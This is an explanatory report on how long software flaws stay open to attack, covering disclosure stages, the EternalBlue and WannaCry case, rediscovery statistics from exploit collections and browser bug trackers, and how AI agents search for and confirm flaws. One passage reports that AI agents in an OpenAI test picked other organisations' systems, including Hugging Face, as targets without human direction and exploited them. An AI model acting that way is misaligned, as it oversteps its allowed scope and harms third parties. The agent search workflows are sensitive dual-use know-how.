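# AI Vulnerability Discovery and the Lifespan of Unpatched Software Flaws

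## What decides how long a software flaw stays open to attack?

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not, such as reveal another person's files or run the attacker's code. Many flaws are small mistakes, such as forgetting to check the length of an incoming message. The program can then work well for years because no ordinary message is long enough to cause trouble. To attack a real system, someone has to write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw. Researchers often stop a step earlier, at a proof of concept, which is an input that shows the flaw is real, typically by crashing the program. To fix the flaw, the program's maker publishes a patch, a corrected piece of the program that users then have to install.

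For decades only people with rare skills could find serious flaws in well-tested software. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to plan and carry out tasks over many steps, now find them too. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) concluded in *SoK*, a review that drew on more than 50,000 sources, that by October 2025 such agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. How much this changes the lifespan of a flaw depends on which parts of that lifespan were long because searching was slow and which were long for other reasons.

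### Four stages

| Stage | It begins when | It ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Latent period | the maker releases code that contains the flaw | anyone first finds the flaw |
| Private life | a finder keeps the flaw secret | the flaw becomes public |
| Embargo | a report reaches the maker, and those who know agree to keep quiet | the maker publishes a fix, or an agreed deadline passes |
| Patch gap | outsiders can first see the fix | the owner of a given system installs it |

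Some flaws skip a stage. If the first finder reports a flaw at once, it has no private life. If a flaw first comes to light in a public attack, the maker has to write the fix with no embargo. Private life and embargo can also overlap. For example, a researcher may report a flaw that a criminal group has been using for a year, and the group keeps using it until the fix comes out.

*Latent period.* *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption libraries, treats a flaw as exploitable from the release of the code until the affected user installs the patch, which is the whole span of the table. During the latent period that exposure is theoretical, because nobody yet knows about the flaw. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated average lifetimes over large samples, because it is hard to determine when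 any single mistake entered a program. Flaws in open-source projects lived about four years on average, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as one would expect if a flaw faced about the same chance of discovery each month, however old it was.

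These figures measure how long flaws remained in the code, so they include any months or years in which someone knew of a flaw and kept it secret. Outsiders have no good way to separate that time from the latent period, when nobody knew of the flaw. Anyone who searches can end the latent period by finding the flaw, including the maker's own testers, a hobbyist or an intelligence agency, and the period lasts longer when the code is neglected.

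A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, named for the number of days the maker has had to repair it. Whoever holds the secret can end the flaw's private life at any moment by telling the maker. The holder can also lose control of the secret if a thief copies the exploit, a victim notices the attack, or another searcher finds the same flaw independently (a rediscovery, or collision). Historically, none of this happened quickly. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) describes a collection of 207 privately held exploits with an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

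Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the maker about a flaw first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. During this period, called the embargo, the maker checks the claim, writes a fix and tests it on each supported version of the product. The maker also reserves a number for the flaw in the CVE list, the public international register of disclosed flaws, and the CVE record is published when the flaw is disclosed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) takes the interval between reserving the number and publishing the record as the period in which the maker knew of the flaw and the public did not. This interval is a lower bound on the time from discovery to publication, because makers reserve a number only after they have accepted a report or confirmed the flaw. A maker with spare engineers can shorten the embargo, a finder can limit its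 length by holding to the deadline, and a leak ends it.

*Patch gap.* Once the fix is public, the flaw becomes an N-day, and each machine stays open to attack until its owner installs the fix. That delay is the machine's patch gap. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, a technique called patch diffing. Makers shorten the gap with automatic updates and lengthen it when they stop supporting old products. The rest depends on whoever runs the machines, and they have often been slow. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for client software took more than six months to reach 90% of a company's computers.

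In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub, a large host of open-source code, estimated typical lengths for most of the stages in this sequence. A flaw went undetected for 218 weeks, the community took 4.4 weeks to produce a fix and another 10 to alert users to it, and projects that applied the fix took about a week to do so. Detection thus accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, though GitHub warned that its method probably overstates that part, and the one-week figure leaves out projects that never applied the fix. GitHub saw faster detection as the way to save time, which is good advice as long as the people who find flaws report them.

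### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The Windows flaw behind EternalBlue went through all four stages, and enough of the dates are public to trace them. EternalBlue was an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers through SMB, the protocol Windows machines use to share files over a network. The agency used it for more than five years, according to former employees quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post story. Early versions crashed many target computers, and for a while the hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept using it.

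It is less clear when the flaw entered Windows. Microsoft had to repair it in Windows XP, released in 2001, so it may have been latent for up to ten years before the agency began using it privately.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency then warned Microsoft, and the flaw stayed under embargo for at most seven months, until Microsoft released the fix, MS17-010, on 14 March 2017. CERT-EU (2017), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, recorded that the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online on 14 April. Microsoft's engineers went through the leaked tools that day and reported in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that MS17-010 already protected against EternalBlue. The leak therefore did no harm to computers that were fully updated.

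The leak mattered a great deal for other computers because the Shadow Brokers had released a working exploit. A bare description of the flaw would still have needed a skilled person to build the attack. Before the end of April, criminals were using the exploit to hijack computers and mine the cryptocurrency Monero, according to a finding by the security firm Proofpoint reported in International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. WannaCry followed on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, and its creators had combined EternalBlue with code that spread from machine to machine without help.

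The WannaCry ransomware reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England and locked 34 of those out of devices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The disruption would have been worse if a researcher had not found and triggered a kill switch in the ransomware that evening.

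Every infected organisation had Windows machines that were either unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Most of the infected devices were unpatched machines running Windows 7, for which a fix had been available since March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the fix, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. The auditors noted that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations from infection.

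Windows XP users were worse off. The March patch for newer versions of Windows had pointed attackers to a flaw that XP shared, but Microsoft did not give ordinary XP users a patch until the day of the attack. It called this step "highly unusual" in *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017).

The NSA could have ended the flaw's secrecy on any day in five years, Microsoft controlled the months-long embargo, and thousands of separate computer departments each had 59 days to install the fix. WannaCry then hit the machines that still lacked it. The count of infected machines leaves out the victims of the secret period, the people and institutions the agency was spying on. Critics of the NSA also pointed out that if the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit before Microsoft had a patch ready, even a careful hospital would have had nothing to install.

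### Why scarce expertise kept software safe

Much software is in no better condition than those hospital computers but has never suffered a serious attack. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, wrote in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that good engineering protected some systems, but so did a "scarcity of elite attention". For example, attackers who wanted to break into browsers became experts in how font libraries arrange their data in memory, tedious knowledge with no other use, because a browser exploit was worth the effort. Nobody put the same effort into printers, routers or the systems of a regional hospital chain, although a criminal who did could have collected a ransom. Companies came to assume this lack of interest was permanent when they decided how much security to buy.

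Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, reports a stronger version of this account from the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who holds that most software's protection was never technical. In his view, a small number of experts worked where the market for zero-days paid best, and everything else was safe because attacking it was not worth their time. Chlipala's account fits printers better than browsers. Chrome and the major phone systems have layers of defence that make an attacker do real work even after a flaw has been found, and one of the veterans Ptacek consulted expects those layers to go on making exploits difficult. The two accounts agree about the many neglected programs.

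Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of safety. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must remain secure even if an enemy steals its design. Only the key, which users can change whenever they like, should have to stay secret. The opposite policy is security by obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing, or not bothering to find out, where a system is weak. Most owners of those printers and routers relied on obscurity by default rather than by choice.

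WannaCry was an early example of what happens when being an uninteresting target no longer protects a system. The attack did not specifically target the English health service. But after the Shadow Brokers released a first-rate exploit for free, its users no longer had to choose their targets, and hospitals that had attracted little interest from attackers were hit along with everyone else. WannaCry relied on an exploit for one flaw, but an AI agent that writes exploits on request could make similar attacks possible for many flaws.

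The shortage of experts is part of why flaws stayed privately known for years, since a second skilled searcher seldom examined the same code. Coordinated disclosure also depends on this shortage. A finder can give the maker 90 days only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, a premise that Lbath and colleagues state outright. The shortage made the patch gap safer too, because patch diffing was slow, specialised work and defenders had some weeks to install their updates. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic write that the scarcity of reverse-engineering skill held up exploit writing more than any other step in an N-day attack.

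Cheap automated search can affect each of these four stages, and shortening a stage does not always help the same side. A maker who finds a flaw in its own code early can remove it before any attacker uses it, while an attacker who finds it equally early gains years to exploit it. During the private life, a second finder helps defenders if that person reports the flaw. During the embargo, a second finder may start attacking while the maker is still testing the fix. In the patch gap, search can only help work out what the patch changes, and it cannot install the update on a hospital computer. For each body of evidence, the question is which of the four stages cheap automated search shortens and whether that helps attackers or defenders.

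## How long did flaws stay secret when people did the searching?

People who hold secret flaws rarely let anyone count them, so most research on rediscovery relies on flaws that somebody chose to report. The main exception is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND that analysed the records of a private collection of 207 exploits. Clary's average of 6.9 years describes this collection.

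### A private collection of 207 exploits

The collection belonged to a group of exploit writers whom Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect their identity. Some members had worked for governments, and governments use many of the group's products, so its collection is a fair guide to what a capable intelligence agency might keep. The exploits date from 2002 to 2016 and attack the products of 64 makers, most often Microsoft and Linux. Three of the group's 20 or so researchers wrote 92 of them, which fits Ptacek's account that experts are scarce. The group held back another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent, because they were too sensitive to share.

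For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart tried to determine when a researcher had found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and when an outsider had made it public. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching the CVE list, mailing lists and the wider web for a matching description. They counted a flaw as public once anyone had described it publicly, even if the writer had taken it for an ordinary bug.

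By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the 207 flaws public, and the group had published another eight itself. Another 66 were still secret in products that their makers maintained, and 13 were secret in abandoned products that will never be fixed. Programmers had removed 21 from the latest version by rewriting the code, apparently without noticing the flaws. The analysts could not determine the status of the remaining 24. Exploit writers told Ablon and Bogart that rewritten code ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did, but in BUSBY's own records rediscovery ended more.

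The average time a flaw stayed secret is hard to calculate because some of the flaws were still secret. Averaging only the flaws that were no longer secret gives about 2.3 years, based on the yearly counts that Ablon and Bogart publish. That is far too short because it leaves out the flaws that lasted longest. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They call such records censored and use survival analysis, a set of methods that counts each patient for as long as anyone observed them.

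Ablon and Bogart applied these methods to 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret or had been made public by outsiders. In the first year after discovery, 26 became public and observation ended for another five. If each of those five counts as half an exploit, 26 out of 124.5 became public, or 21%, and 79% stayed secret. Of the 96 exploits that remained at the start of the second year, 10 became public and observation ended for seven. By the same method, 11% became public that year, which lowers the share still secret to 71%. Repeating this calculation for each year produces a survival curve.

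On that curve, a quarter of the exploits had become public by 1.51 years, half by 5.07 years and three-quarters by 9.53 years. The NSA's five years with EternalBlue were therefore close to the median. The estimate for the longest-lived exploits rests on very little evidence. Ablon and Bogart could follow only three exploits past their ninth year, and when one of those became public, the estimated share still secret fell from 33% to 20%. The often-quoted finding that a quarter of exploits stay secret for more than 9.5 years depends on that one discovery.

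Calculating the mean requires the whole curve, including the part beyond the ten or so years that anyone had observed. Ablon and Bogart therefore assumed that a secret flaw has the same chance of becoming public each year, however long it has already been secret. Under this assumption, the yearly rate is the number of discoveries divided by the exploits' combined time under observation. There were 63 discoveries over roughly 434 exploit-years, a rate of 0.145 a year. The average life is one divided by that rate, or 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

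The assumption of a constant rate fits the data imperfectly. A flaw's chance of becoming public was 21% in the first year and only about 9% to 13% in each of the next five. Ablon and Bogart considered the rate close enough to constant, given the uncertainty in each year's figure. But if the early peak is real, a flaw that has stayed secret for a year is much less likely than a new one to be rediscovered in the coming year.

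They also tested whether traits such as the type of mistake, the platform or the kind of attack predicted how long a flaw stayed secret. None made a statistically significant difference. Flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, stayed secret for 6.5 years on average, against 6.9 for those in closed-source programs. With only 63 discoveries to divide among the categories, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Seven of the nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders became public, after a much shorter average of 1.4 years. When a group buys an exploit, the seller also knows about the flaw.

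Exploits stayed secret for much longer than they took to write. The median time from discovering a flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. BUSBY's researchers finished almost a third of their exploits within a week and 71% within a month, though the slowest took 955 days. The records do not include the time spent finding the flaw, but one company told Ablon and Bogart that its searches averaged about a month. Assuming a salary of $150,000 plus overheads, they estimated that the labour for a typical exploit cost about $30,000, excluding failed searches and test equipment. Less than two months of skilled work could therefore provide access that lasted a median of five years.

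### How a 5.7% yearly rate fits with a 6.9-year life

Ablon and Bogart also reported that, after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days. This collision rate matters to governments deciding whether to keep a flaw or tell the maker, because a low rate suggests that rivals are unlikely to know of the same flaws. The rate seems inconsistent with the average life of 6.9 years, which implies that about 13.5% of flaws become public each year. At 5.7% a year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years.

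The two figures come from different calculations. For the collision rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that checks its stock at regular intervals and throws out whatever has become public. They calculated the share thrown out in each year of the data and took the median, 5.76%. The stock was 192 exploits, including many that the survival analysis had left out, such as those for flaws in abandoned products, in rewritten code or of uncertain status. These make the stock larger but add few or no discoveries. The stock in any given year also contained many older flaws that had already survived the riskier first year.

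Taking the median lowers the result further, because discoveries came in bunches and a median gives no extra weight to an exceptionally bad year. The standard deviation across years (6.79 points) was larger than the median itself. The effect is greater over shorter intervals. Most 90-day periods had very few discoveries, and their median was only 0.87%. The 30-day median was zero, even though outsiders did find some of the flaws in particular months.

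Ablon and Bogart's 40% collision rate for the full 14 years is the share of all the exploits that had become public by March 2016, including the eight that BUSBY published itself. Many of the exploits were only a few years old by then. The average life of 6.9 years implies that about 87% would have become public if BUSBY had held every exploit for 14 years.

| What the figure measures | Exploits counted | Result |
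|---|---|---|
| New flaws that became public within a year | 127 | 21% |
| Yearly chance implied by the average life of 6.9 years | 127 | 13.5% |
| Share of the stock that became public in the median year | 192 | 5.76% |
| Share of the stock that became public in the median 90 days | 192 | 0.87% |
| Share of all exploits that had become public by March 2016 | 207 | 40% |

The first row is for someone who has just found a flaw, and the third is for an agency that wants to know how much of an old, mixed stock of flaws it will lose in an ordinary year. Ablon and Bogart warned that people who argue over whether overlap is high or low seldom say which interval they mean, and that without one the data can support almost any position.

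### Flaws that two people reported

Software makers can also estimate how often flaws are rediscovered by counting duplicate reports. When two people independently report the same flaw, the maker can mark the second report as a duplicate, then calculate the share of flaws that have duplicates. This rate covers only the time between the first report and the public fix, because people have little reason to report the flaw again after that.

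*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used this idea to test an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla. Rescorla held that programs contain so many flaws that two people will rarely find the same one. Attackers would therefore probably never have found a flaw that a well-meaning researcher reports, but the patch reveals the flaw to all of them, and many users are slow to install the patch. On this view, looking for flaws in order to fix them does more harm than good.

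Ozment examined the 288 flaws that Microsoft announced in its security bulletins between 2002 and 2004. Microsoft had credited a finder for 182 of them, and for 14 of those (7.7%), he confirmed from public statements or emails that two or three people had found the flaw independently. In one case, Microsoft received three reports between 6 May and 7 July 2004 and published the fix on 13 July. In another, Microsoft took more than two years to publish a fix, and the second report arrived only ten weeks before the fix. Ozment thought his count was probably too low, since Microsoft may not have credited every later finder. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but they show that Rescorla was wrong to treat rediscovery as negligible.

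Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) made a much larger count in *Taking Stock*, using records of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. The first version, published in July 2017, contained a counting error because it relied on the "duplicate" label in Chromium's public bug tracker. Many of the reports with that label came from one person reporting the same flaw twice or from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, which feeds programs junk input until they crash (a technique called fuzzing) and files its own reports.

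After feedback from reviewers, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, counted a rediscovery only when two different parties reported the flaw, and published a revised version in October. The rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. They also removed a thought experiment that applied their rates to an estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws, because nobody outside the government knows what that stock contains.

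In the revised data, 340 of 2,679 flaws (12.7%) were independently rediscovered at least once. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that is two flaws out of 57, and the project's records are incomplete. In 2014, a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only the Google researcher.

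In the revised count, Herr and colleagues treated a flaw as rediscovered if both ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher found it. They argued that fuzzers are widely available, so an attacker could find the flaw the same way. This choice is reasonable but still open to dispute, and it means the Chrome rate already includes some searching by machines.

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the recorded rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. By then, someone else had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws. After three months, the shares were 9.5% and 20.2%. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscoveries came more than six months after the first report.

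Quick fixing explains part of this pattern. If Google fixed a flaw within three weeks, nobody had a reason to report it in the second month. Survival analysis would have dropped that flaw from the count on the day of the fix, but Herr and colleagues kept dividing by all the flaws. Their three-month and one-year rates therefore underestimate how often flaws that stayed open that long would be reported again.

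Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues extended the count for the two browsers in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023). Their data cover more than 31,000 reports of every severity, from 2008 to 2022 for Chromium and from 2012 to 2022 for Firefox. They compared stable releases, which ordinary people use, with development releases, which mainly testers use.

| Release | Average time to fix | Outside reporters | Flaws found again |
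|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, development | 12 days | 198 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 74 days | 413 | 9.3% |
| Chromium, stable | 81 days | 1,297 | 8.6% |
| Firefox, development | 103 days | 285 | 12.4% |

In Chromium, flaws in stable releases were twice as likely to have a second finder as flaws in development releases, but stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters. In Firefox, stable releases also attracted more reporters, but their flaws were less likely to have a second finder. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, presumably because earlier testing has already removed the easy ones. The table also shows that the time to fix matters, since rediscovery was rarest where the maker fixed flaws in 12 days and most common where fixes took 103. But a rediscovery rate of 4.3% in 12 days is a faster pace than 8.6% in 81 days, which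 again suggests that second finders tend to come soon after the first or not at all.

Counting reports instead of flaws also makes rediscovery look more common. In a typical year about 18% of all Chromium reports were duplicates, partly because some flaws were reported many times. Herr and colleagues found that about a fifth of the rediscovered Chrome flaws, and about 30% of those in Firefox and Android, had more than two finders. One flaw in their data had 11 duplicates.

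### Why the estimates disagree

The two studies' estimates differ most over 90 days. Ablon and Bogart put the collision rate at 0.87%, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Herr and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the two studies' questions and methods. Much of it comes from Ablon and Bogart's use of a median over a stock of old and new flaws. In BUSBY's data, 21% of new flaws became public within a year. If those discoveries were spread evenly over the year, between 5% and 6% would have become public in the first 90 days, which is still below Chrome's 9.5%, but by less than a factor of two.

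The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between the flaws. People who report flaws to software makers send in whatever they find, including many shallow mistakes that anyone with a fuzzer could find. Private exploit writers need flaws that will last. Some of those Ablon and Bogart interviewed took pride in never using automatic tools, and one advised others to search the most annoying parts of the code, where few people have the patience to look. Severity may matter too. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programs, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% at the next two severity levels.

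The software also matters, mainly because it determines how many people are searching. The Android data cover 17 months starting in July 2015, when a security firm announced Stagefright, a group of flaws that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Researchers rushed to examine the same code, and several of the Android rediscoveries were related flaws. Similarly, when it emerged that Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, had used flaws in how computers handle fonts, so many researchers looked for others that, according to Ablon and Bogart, they virtually wiped out the whole class.

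Ozment had already suggested why searchers converge on the same flaws. They use similar tools, and when someone discovers a new type of mistake, others check popular products for it. Sometimes searchers suddenly take an interest in a part of a system they had overlooked, as when researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries between August and October 2004. Rediscovery rates therefore depend on what searchers are interested in at the time as well as on how hard a flaw is to find, so a rate from one period may not hold in the next.

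Researchers must also decide when two findings are the same flaw. BUSBY held three exploits by the same analyst that turned out to use a single flaw, which the group realised only when a public advisory described it. Ozment noted a possible error in the other direction, that Microsoft might have merged two similar flaws into one and credited both finders. In other cases, someone finds a different flaw in the same stretch of code. Ablon and Bogart counted 24 of these near misses among BUSBY's exploits. In nine of them, BUSBY's flaw was still secret even though the maker had patched the nearby one, while in 13 others it had become public.

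None of these studies could observe how often two groups find the same flaw and both keep it secret, which is the case that worries governments most. Ablon and Bogart used public discovery as a stand-in for discovery by a rival and admitted that this was a weak assumption. Rival agencies might find the same flaws more often than the study's figures suggest, since they have similar targets and methods. They might also do so less often, because a team with a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. Atefi and colleagues found that the flaws attackers exploited in the two browsers differed in type from those outside researchers reported, which is a further reason not to treat one group as a model of the other.

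The Shadow Brokers leak is rare evidence of the flaws a government actually held. Of the five serious flaws in it, someone else had already used one in attacks, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues mention the resulting 20% rediscovery rate but advise treating it sceptically, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock was leaked.

As a rough human baseline, the chance that someone else would find a newly found serious flaw in popular software and make it known within three months was probably between 5% and 20%, depending on how many people were searching the same code. For a flaw that had already stayed secret for a year, BUSBY's records suggest a chance of about 10% for each further year. Both estimates leave out rediscovery by people who kept quiet, so the chance that someone else knew of the flaw was higher.

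### Time in the code and time under attack

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws in open-source code lasted about four years on average from their introduction to their repair. BUSBY's average is longer, at 6.9 years, even though it covers only the part of that time when a flaw was privately known. This is because a study of repaired flaws leaves out those that nobody has found yet, whereas the 6.9-year figure allows for exploits that were still secret. The fairer comparison is with the BUSBY exploits that had already become public, which had stayed secret for about 2.3 years on average.

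Rescorla's older data agree fairly well with the four-year figure. Ozment reports that Rescorla looked at 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002 and estimated that it would take at least about 2.5 years to find half of any group. If the rate of discovery were constant, that would mean an average of 3.6 years in the code. Ozment criticised the records behind this estimate because they often gave the wrong dates for when a flaw entered a program and when someone found it, so the agreement may be partly luck.

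Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras measured how long flaws stayed secret after the first attack. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), they used records of files downloaded on 11 million computers to look for attacks that began before a flaw was publicly announced. On average, the attacks had been going on for 312 days before the flaw became public. This is much shorter than BUSBY's figures, partly because an owner may hold a flaw for years before using it. Bilge and Dumitras could also study only attacks that somebody eventually recognised, which leaves out the most successful ones.

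Their result also undermines Rescorla's assumption that an attacker could not use a secret flaw many times before hitting a closely watched computer and revealing the flaw. Attackers went on using such flaws for most of a year. Similarly, none of the exploit writers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed that a customer's use of an exploit had ever exposed the underlying flaw, although they admitted that customers seldom told them how, or even whether, they had used it.

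## What can AI systems find on their own, and what does it cost?

The exploit writers Ablon and Bogart studied typically needed a month or two to develop each working attack. An AI agent does much the same work, but its operator can run a thousand copies at once and pays by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word.

### How an agent searches

People who use AI agents to search a lot of code usually break the job into steps, though in principle they could tell an agent to find a flaw and let it work on its own. Okta, which makes login software, reports in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) that it gave its agents a fixed sequence of steps to keep them on task.

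The agent must first choose where to look. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than a model can read at once. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes an open-source tool that cuts a program into self-contained pieces and discards those that no outside input can reach. This reduces the code left to analyse by up to 97%.

The agent then reads a piece of the code and forms a hypothesis about a flaw. For example, if a function copies a message into a 512-byte space using a length supplied by the sender, and nothing checks that length, a sender could write past the end of the space. *Revelio*, an agent that looks for mistakes of this kind, starts from hypotheses because human experts do. A long investigation produces more text than a model can process at once, so the agent in the workflow from APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026)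 keeps a journal on disk. It begins each new stage with an empty memory and reads the journal to continue the investigation.

Next the agent builds the program on an isolated machine and sends it an overlong message. If nothing happens, the agent looks for the reason. If it finds, for example, that an earlier function rejects long messages, it drops the hypothesis. Agents can also set up older automatic tools. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day. The engineers estimated that building it by hand would have taken them several weeks. The model tracked which parts of the code its test inputs had reached and used that to decide where to direct more inputs.

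A crash is good evidence of a flaw, but many crashes come from the same mistake, or from one the maker already knows about. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites an example from CyberGym, a test of AI systems' security skills, in which researchers sorted through 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine zero-days. OpenAnt filters its candidates before running anything. The model plays an attacker with realistic limits, which should eliminate "attacks" that work only for someone who already has the administrator's password.

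PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, tried several tools on one flaw. An autonomous agent failed to find it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and the strongest commercial models found it only some of the time. A weaker model running on a local computer found it every time, because a simple script made it read the whole program file by file, which used 120 million tokens. One flaw is weak evidence, but the result suggests that when a mistake is visible within a single file, an attacker can make up for a weaker model by having it read all the code.

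### Why memory mistakes are the easiest to confirm

The overlong message exploits a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a task. Programmers have good tools for catching these flaws, such as memory checkers, which stop the program at the first bad access and print the line of code responsible. The rule against such access is the same for every program, so a checker needs no information about what the program is for, and an agent can run it thousands of times and trust the result.

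A logic flaw is different because the program runs exactly as written. For example, a shop's website may let customers open each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address, and the site doesn't crash when they do. To recognise the flaw, the agent has to know who should be able to see an invoice, and often nobody has written that down. It may therefore miss the flaw or report a page that the shop made public on purpose.

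Agents do better with logic flaws when someone can turn the attacker's goal into a test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, gave models 12 flawed smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and measured how much money each model stole in a simulation. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, took $35 million and was the only one to break every contract. It also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, and wrote an exploit that forges the certificates websites use to prove their identity. That result is easy to check because the library either accepts a forged certificate or rejects it. Where no such test exists, a person still has to decide whether a finding is a real flaw. Counts of AI findings may therefore overrepresent memory mistakes, and they are poor evidence of how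 many logic flaws the same agents missed.

### From assistant to unattended searcher

Lbath and colleagues traced how much of this work people still had to do. They rated each system on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars, and gave a system a level only if most of its results proved valid. In early 2024 language models did single steps that people specified, such as writing a test for a fuzzer or drafting a fix. Later that year the first agents planned a whole search and found zero-days that received CVE numbers, but a person still had to prepare each target or help the agent when it got stuck. By mid-2025 agents could finish a search of a given target on their own.

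| Date | System | What it searched | Human help during the search | Findings that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RepoAudit | Source code | Some | 94% |
| June 2025 | XBOW | Companies with bug bounty programs | None | 72% of 886 |
| August 2025 | A research system | Android apps | None | 97% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Open-source code that experts had examined for years | None | 90.6% of 1,752 |
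| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model | One production codebase | None | 94.5% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because different people judged each one and the targets varied in difficulty. Software maintainers judged RepoAudit's reports, and bounty programs judged XBOW's. XBOW's staff had reviewed its reports before sending them. Without XBOW's result, Lbath and colleagues would date the first unattended searches to August 2025. The percentages also measure only precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed, because there is no complete list of the flaws in any large program.

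Lbath and colleagues were looking for the best that anyone had demonstrated, so these systems don't represent AI reports in general. In 2025, only about 5% of all reports sent to curl, a widely used data transfer tool, were valid.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test chose other organisations' systems as targets without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in those systems. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and one of the victims, and the independent evaluator METR both confirmed this.

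### Project Glasswing

The largest search so far whose results outsiders have checked began in April 2026. Anthropic judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, so it gave the model only to about 50 partners, including Cisco and Cloudflare, that build or maintain software much of the internet depends on. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their software before attackers had similar models.

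Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two ratings, within a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical, and its team considered the rate of false reports better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave few other details because users had not yet widely installed the fixes, so the figure of 10,000 rests on the partners' own counts.

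The 90.6% in the table comes from a separate search. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and got 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. The model was much better at telling whether a flaw was real than how severe it was, and it overrated nearly a third of the real ones. Anthropic expects that checking all 6,202 would confirm almost 3,900 serious flaws. That projection assumes the unchecked reports are as good as the checked ones, and it would be too high if reviewers had started with the most convincing reports.

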